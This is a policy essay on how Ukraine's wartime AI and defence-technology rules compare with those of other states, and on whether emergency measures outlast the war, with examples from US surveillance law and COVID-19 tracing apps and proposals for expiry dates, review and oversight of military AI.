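War is a poor explanation for excluding defence from AI regulation. The EU, South Korea and Vietnam all did so without fighting a war, and the reasons in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act are unrelated to war. Ukraine's digital ministry gives a wartime reason, that Russia would not accept the same limits. That reason may be sincere, but Ukraine would probably have copied the exclusion from EU law even if it had been at peace.

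The war is not the main reason Ukraine started with voluntary rules. Israel had settled on that approach before its war began in October 2023, and Britain had no general AI law in 2025 despite having far more money for regulators. Ukraine had no AI law before the invasion, but the war probably delayed one by making a regulator harder to pay for.

The war may even have made a binding law more likely. Ukraine has to adopt the EU's AI rules because it is a candidate for membership, and few EU governments were ready to accept its candidacy before 2022. Without the invasion, Ukraine might have kept voluntary rules for much longer, as Israel has.

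War explains more about the changes in military approval, which came after fighting began. Ukraine shortened its approval of new weapons after the invasion, and Israel's reported order on strikes came on the first day of the war. Governments at peace also want faster military adoption, as the American defence bill shows, but Congress combined its measures with new standards, while Ukraine mostly removed checks.

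War gives a government a reason to change who approves weapons and strikes, but the government's own habits affect who gets that power. The Ukrainian state relied on volunteers and private companies from the start and gave money to military units. The Russian state distrusts independent organisations and brought them under its control.

The comparison is least clear about whether war stops governments from writing rules for military AI. Britain and the United States have published such rules, and South Korea is planning a law, while none of the three states at war has published a comparable framework. War may not be the reason, because the American directive is older than most of today's military AI, and there is little sign that Ukraine had such rules before 2022 and abandoned them. Wealth could also explain the difference, since the Pentagon employs many more lawyers and testers than Ukraine's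 defence ministry can. South Korea is a more useful example for Kyiv than Britain or the United States, because it also faces a hostile neighbour that is unlikely to copy its restrictions, yet legislators from its two largest parties still proposed a defence AI law.

### Few cases and hidden rules

Eight cases are too few to show a statistical pattern. Three of the eight have a general AI law in force, counting the EU as one case and Taiwan's mild act as a law, and none of those three is at war. If the laws had been distributed at random, there would have been about an 18% chance (10 in 56) that none of the three states at war had one. Adding Vietnam and Japan, which also have AI laws, would reduce the figure to about 8%. Adding peaceful countries without an AI law would raise it again. The choice of countries therefore affects the result almost as much as the war does.

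The categories are also rough. Poland and the Baltic states are in the EU, but they have reason to fear Russia. Israel had years of smaller conflicts before 2023, and Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, so neither provides a clear peacetime baseline. ChatGPT also appeared between the invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza, and prompted governments around the world to reconsider their AI rules. South Korean legislators proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years, according to 김. A change in Ukraine's AI policy after 2022 could likewise be a response to ChatGPT rather than to the war.

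Secrecy especially distorts the findings on military AI. Public knowledge of Israel's targeting systems comes largely from anonymous officers, and Russia publishes little. Either army might have strict internal rules or none. Ukraine publishes more than Russia because it wants foreign investors and allies, so its shortcuts are easier to find. In a comparison based on public documents, governments that publish their safeguards will tend to look best, and those that publish their exemptions will tend to look worst.

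Alliances also affect how a country governs military AI. The American troops stationed in South Korea give Seoul more time to debate a defence AI law than Kyiv has. Ukraine's allies pay for many of its weapons and could ask for tests or legal reviews in return. States at peace also copy Ukraine. Britain and Denmark are training models on Ukrainian combat data, and armies elsewhere are studying Ukraine's drones. If a government at peace speeds up weapons approval because of what it has learned from Ukraine, the war has influenced both countries being compared, and the comparison will understate the war's effect.

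Moldova would be a closer match to Ukraine on civilian AI rules than any of these eight states. It applied to join the EU within days of Ukraine, became a candidate on the same day and received the same request to adopt the AI Act early. It is much smaller and has fewer AI companies, but it is not fighting a war. If Moldova also takes until 2028 to set up a regulator, Ukraine's slow pace probably has more to do with the difficulty of adopting EU law than with the war.

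## Whether wartime AI rules outlast the war

Ukraine adopted many of its AI arrangements to get through the war, but they may outlast it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the powers a government gains in an emergency shrink afterwards, but not to their old size. He called this the ratchet effect.

American federal spending around the First World War follows this pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to about $3 billion a year by the mid-1920s. That was still four times the pre-war figure, although inflation and interest on war debt account for a good part of the difference.

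*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) describes what sustains the ratchet effect, in which government does not fully shrink back after a crisis. Some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, and courts follow precedents from the crisis. Above all, the public gets used to a more active government. People inside and outside the state who benefit from these changes help preserve them. In Ukraine, they could include officials who run Brave1 and companies whose main customer is the army.

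The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) reject the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*. They argue that it identifies no mechanism that would let constitutional powers grow but stop them from shrinking. They also find it implausible that people would keep agreeing to emergency powers if they could expect to be stuck with them. They add that a ratchet can be good, because sometimes the status quo should change.

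The objection about the mechanism is stronger for constitutional powers than for agencies and contracts. If the Ukrainian government closed Brave1, for example, identifiable people would lose jobs or grants. The last objection is important for Ukraine because some of what the country built during the war, such as a quick way for soldiers to report faulty equipment, would be worth keeping.

### The PATRIOT Act and the tracing apps

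The record of American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is mixed, though Econlib, an economics website, gives it as a later example of the ratchet. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 let investigators obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence case, where the old law had covered four types of business record, and allowed wiretaps that follow a person from one phone to another. In 2004 Congress added a power to monitor suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group or government. Congress set all three powers to expire on 31 December 2005.

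Congress then extended them at least eight times, once for only five weeks, according to Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had used the records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The controversy made renewal harder, and the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed them with new limits. They expired again on 15 March 2020, and Congress had still not renewed them a year later.

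The expiry returned these parts of the law to their wording of 25 October 2001, as the US Department of Justice explained in a letter to two senators. This was a reversal, but it came 14 years after the original expiry date. Investigators can still use the expired powers in investigations that began before the expiry, or for offences committed before it.

A related power is proving harder to end. Section 702 of the same surveillance law lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues because a court had approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In mid-November, Congress had still not settled whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill. The government will try hard to keep it because it depends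 on it heavily. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that officials estimate this collection contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

COVID-19 contact-tracing systems are better evidence for Posner and Vermeule. The app for England and Wales closed on 27 April 2023, according to *NHS COVID-19 app statistics*. Australia stopped collecting data through its COVIDSafe app on 16 August 2022. The law required the health department to delete the data it held, and the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, confirmed that it had. Germany put its app into "hibernation" on 1 June 2023, according to the German Federal Government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*. The app stayed on people's phones but no longer warned them of contacts.

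Singapore also closed its contact-tracing system, but only after police had used its data in a murder investigation. A minister had promised that the TraceTogether app would be used only to contain COVID-19. After the authorities disclosed the police use in January 2021, the government apologised but decided to put police access in specific cases into law, Fortune (2021) reported. The police had asked for the data only once and got nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021). By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted all the personal tracing data except those from the murder case, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

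The contact-tracing apps were easy to give up because few officials or companies depended on them and they had little use once governments stopped tracing contacts. The threat of terrorism has no clear end, so there was always a reason to renew the PATRIOT Act powers. Ukraine's position is closer to the American one, because it would still border Russia after a ceasefire, and software that finds people in drone video has many peacetime uses.

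### What ends with martial law

Ukraine's parliament has regularly voted to extend martial law. The July 2026 extension was the twentieth in a row, according to KP.UA's *Верховна Рада подовжила воєнний стан та загальну мобілізацію до 31 жовтня*. In October, 293 members voted to extend it for another 90 days, until 29 January 2027, as Центр журналистских расследований's *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней* (2026) reported.

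These votes are a weak check on any particular AI measure because members approve or reject the military's emergency powers as a whole. A member who objects to facial recognition searches at checkpoints can't vote against them without voting to end all of those powers. Many AI arrangements don't depend on these votes.

| Arrangement | When it ends | How it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour clearance of defence drafts, without the usual reviews | With martial law | Resolutions already adopted this way stay in force |
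| Approval of weapons for wartime use | With the war | The state could convert it into full approval |
| Limits on privacy under the president's decree | With martial law | Parliament could put similar powers into ordinary law |
| Online recruitment and other Cabinet experiments | On their own dates | The Cabinet could extend them or make them permanent |
| Refusal to let the International Criminal Court try Ukrainians for war crimes | Seven years after Ukraine joined, around the end of 2031 | Ukraine would need a new legal basis |
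| Brave1, the points scheme for confirmed strikes and simpler weapons paperwork | No announced date | They continue unless somebody ends them |
| Diia.AI and police use of Clearview AI | No announced date | They continue while agencies want them and the companies supply the software |

The wartime approvals will probably be the hardest to end on time. CSIS reported that officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops. But the defence ministry codified more than 2,500 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2025 and 2026 alone, and testing and approval used to take one to two years for each. Many of these products will be obsolete by the end of the war and need no review. For the rest, officials would have to hire far more testers, withdraw equipment that soldiers rely on, or accept the wartime paperwork as good enough, which would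 be by far the easiest option.

Emergency powers can also move into ordinary law before the emergency ends. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Before ending it two years later, France passed a law that kept versions of several of the emergency powers. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions are generally badly designed for the return to normal. The same could happen in Ukraine if parliament passes the bill for a national camera network as an ordinary statute, because the cameras could then keep operating after martial law ends.

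Even after a rule expires, the data collected and models trained under it can remain. Australia's law dealt with this by requiring deletion. It is unclear whether any Ukrainian rule requires agencies to delete checkpoint photographs or face-search records when martial law ends.

### From the army to the police

If the war ends, hundreds of Ukrainian drone companies will lose much of their military business. Many already had idle factories in 2025 because they lacked contracts. Police forces, border guards, railways and farms are obvious customers for drones that can find and follow things, and many of the soldiers who know how to use them will be looking for civilian jobs.

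Much of this would be useful. A model that spots people from the air can help find a lost child, and one that recognises mines can help clear fields. But Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation does not plan to have the licensing system for defence products, the regulator bill or the risk classification of AI systems ready before the second half of 2028. If the fighting stopped in mid-2027, companies would have at least a year to sell military models to the police before any of these checks existed. By then the police would have contracts, trained staff and success stories, which are small-scale versions of Higgs's mechanisms.

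The Cabinet could close much of that gap without waiting for the AI law by passing a short resolution that requires state bodies to record such transfers. Recording each system would take an agency perhaps an hour, and a future regulator would at least know what to inspect first.

### Exports and soldiers' inventions

The rules the government approved in June 2026 for licensing the state's defence inventions also reward soldiers who develop technology (Albul, 2026, *Уряд підтримав новий порядок ліцензування оборонних технологій*). If a company pays a million hryvnias for software that a drone unit wrote to keep track of targets, the soldiers who wrote it get at least 250,000.

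This is fair to the soldiers and gives the army a reason to share good ideas instead of leaving them in one brigade. It also gives people a financial interest in a technology's long-term success, and some of them may serve in the units that test it. An officer whose team earns fees from a guidance program is in a poor position to judge whether it is safe. The ministry could require a different unit to test the technology, though this would slow approval a little where only one unit knows the system well.

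Exports would extend the effects of wartime approval beyond Ukraine. A foreign army buying a drone may take its Ukrainian approval and combat use as proof of quality, although the approval rests largely on the manufacturer's own tests and was meant to last only for the war. States party to Additional Protocol I must still review the weapon's legality themselves. A buyer in another climate, or one that expects to fight near civilians, should also test the drone again, since a model trained on Ukrainian fields may do badly in a city.

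The ministry's plan could loosen or tighten export rules. It calls for a "flexible" export control regime but also for aligning Ukrainian controls with American and EU requirements, both by December 2028. The alignment is partly meant to give Ukraine access to its partners' dual-use technology, which they will be reluctant to share if Ukrainian companies can resell it freely. Foreign demand may therefore sustain the industry after the war but also lead the state to supervise it more closely.

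### Allies as imitators

Ukraine's allies are already working with its methods and data. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Britain is helping to fund an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, and that American soldiers have used Hornet attack drones, whose design reflects lessons from the war, in several NATO exercises in Eastern Europe. Ukraine plans to connect its Defence AI Factory to EU and NATO programmes by December 2028.

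A country can copy a weapon without copying the rules for approving it. An American unit that flies a Hornet must still follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. There is little public evidence so far that any ally has copied Ukraine's practice of approving drones on the manufacturer's evidence or of awarding points for confirmed strikes. Closer ties with allies could make Ukraine's rules stricter, because its companies would have to meet NATO standards to take part in joint projects.

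The stronger influence may be on what officials in other countries regard as normal. An official who proposes approving an AI-guided weapon in two weeks can now cite Ukraine as a precedent, which was not possible before 2022. How well that precedent supports the proposal depends on which checks Ukraine dropped and how many faults got through as a result, and Ukraine has not published a count of those faults.

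### Expiry dates

Adding an expiry date to a measure doesn't delay its adoption, so expiry dates suit emergencies. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers 47 jurisdictions, of which 33 declared a national emergency over the pandemic. Most of the declarations were set to expire automatically, usually after one to 12 months, as were a large majority of the special COVID-19 statutes.

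Sunset clauses can be common without working well, because legislators can renew a power out of habit or attach the renewal to a bill that nobody wants to defeat, as the American government's opponents fear with Section 702 and the defence bill. A useful power may also lapse by accident if parliament is busy or deadlocked.

Ukraine could reduce both risks by giving each important AI measure its own expiry date and its own vote. Software approvals could also expire unless the manufacturer submits field results. The ministry would have to be selective. If it required six-monthly renewals for all 1,526 models it codified in the first eight months of 2026, it would face about 250 renewals a month, on top of roughly 190 new models a month. Limiting the rule to software that can choose a target would keep the number small.

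### Review after deployment

Reviewing a system after soldiers or officials start using it avoids delay at the beginning but takes up some of their time later. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, considers such reviews central to whether expiry clauses work, but difficult to do well. Australia's audit of COVIDSafe was fairly simple because the regulator only had to check whether the department had stopped collecting data and deleted the data it already held.

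A guidance program is much harder to review because finding a rare error takes many flights, so a reviewer learns very little about safety from 20 videos of successful attacks. If a program makes no wrong hits in 100 independently checked attacks, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Reviewers need about 300 attacks without a wrong hit to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and those attacks have to resemble the conditions in which crews will use the program next.

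Reviews also fail when nobody has to act on them. By the time the results arrive, a brigade may depend on the drone and have no replacement. The ministry could decide before deployment which results would lead it to restrict the software. For example, after two confirmed hits on the wrong target, it might ban the software's use near towns until the manufacturer finds the cause. Commanders would know the rule and could keep other drones in reserve.

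### Records for later investigation

Good records let investigators examine decisions that nobody had time to check during the fighting. If the control station logs the details of each launch automatically, record-keeping adds no time. Writing them by hand could take several minutes, and exhausted crews would skip it.

Strike videos and Clearview's case numbers already provide part of this record, but crews have no reason to upload video of a strike on the wrong car, which investigators would most need to see. Someone could also falsify or destroy the records, and a leak could help Russia.

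Keeping records for investigators conflicts with deleting data to protect privacy. Ukraine's law sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so a strike log may be needed decades later, while photographs of innocent travellers should be deleted quickly. Singapore faced a smaller version of this conflict and deleted everyone's contact-tracing data except the data from one murder case. Ukraine could store the logs of lethal strikes in a sealed archive that only a court can open, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule. Someone outside the army would need to keep the archive, because otherwise the units with the most to hide would control the evidence.

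### A regulator with security clearance

A regulator can't supervise military AI if the army refuses to show it anything. Getting security clearance for a small team of lawyers and engineers would probably take months, and Ukraine has few people to spare. Once in place, the team would not have to delay urgent decisions. In Britain, ministers can issue an urgent surveillance warrant at once, but an independent judicial commissioner must review it within three working days and can cancel it. Similarly, a Ukrainian commander could start using an urgently needed targeting program immediately, and the regulator could review it soon afterward and withdraw approval if necessary.

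The American experience shows how secret oversight can go wrong. In 1978 Congress created a surveillance court whose judges can see classified evidence. The court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records, usually with nobody there to argue against the government. The public learned of the programme through leaks in 2013, and two years later an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

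Ukraine's regulator would therefore need someone whose job is to argue against approval, and a duty to publish at least how many systems it reviewed and how many it refused. Good Authority, a political science website, cites research suggesting that independent watchdogs help stop governments from keeping emergency powers. Ukrainian groups such as Digital Security Lab could act as watchdogs, but only if the regulator publishes enough information for them to question its decisions.

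### Separate rules for defensive systems

Faster approval for weapons that only stop incoming attacks would save time where delay is most dangerous. The Pentagon's directive already lets some human-supervised systems that protect bases and ships against sudden attacks skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

The exemption works only if officials can tell the two groups apart, and a label such as "defensive", as in Oleksii Kostenko's "defensive acceleration", is too easy to interpret broadly. An approval that specifies the permitted target and place would be harder to abuse. For example, the ministry could let an interceptor choose its own targets if it attacks only uncrewed aircraft, flies above a set height and stays over Ukrainian-held territory. If an update changed any of these limits, the product would have to go back through the ordinary procedure, and the ministry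 would need to check the software to enforce this rule.

### Whether states at peace should copy Ukraine

The case for copying Ukraine's speed is that a country may have no time to learn it once a war begins. Ukraine's pre-war system took nearly seven years at best to develop and deliver a new weapon. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units often devised new ways to fight drones before formal purchasing could respond, and they warn that NATO's air defence may be too expensive to sustain against cheap drones. They want NATO to go beyond cooperation and gradually bring Ukraine into Europe's military technology industry.

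Critics can still object to countries at peace copying Ukraine's wartime rules. Ukraine dropped checks because each month of delay led to deaths at the front. A government that puts its chance of being attacked in the next year at 2% has only about a 1% chance of being attacked in the next six months, so getting a drone six months earlier is unlikely to make a difference in that time. A faulty drone would also do little harm in a warehouse, so the immediate stakes are low whether or not the country skips the checks. But a country at peace has plenty of time for testing and little reason to give it up. If it adopted the exemptions, there would also be no end of a war that might prompt their repeal. Vitaliy Goncharuk's complaint about incompatible drones and weak oversight of units' purchases is another reason for caution.

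The critics have the better argument about approval rules, but the supporters are right about wartime practices. Even if no war came, a state at peace would benefit from copying the parts of the Ukrainian system that make fast decisions less risky, such as free test ranges, direct fault reports from soldiers and small purchases that it can drop without losing much money.

A country can also write its emergency procedure in advance, when there is time to debate it. Ukraine did this to some extent when its Cabinet adopted shortcuts for defence drafts eight weeks before the invasion. Higgs similarly recommends changing the machinery of government to make it harder for officials to adopt poorly justified measures in a crisis. The procedure could specify which tests officials may skip, which they may only postpone, and when they must complete the postponed ones.

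A government might find a reason to use the procedure early because it is already law. Legislators could require a separate vote to activate it, and let it lapse after 90 days unless they renew each exemption by name. Ukraine's parliament already votes about that often on extending martial law, so adding a list of exemptions to the vote would not slow anyone at the front.
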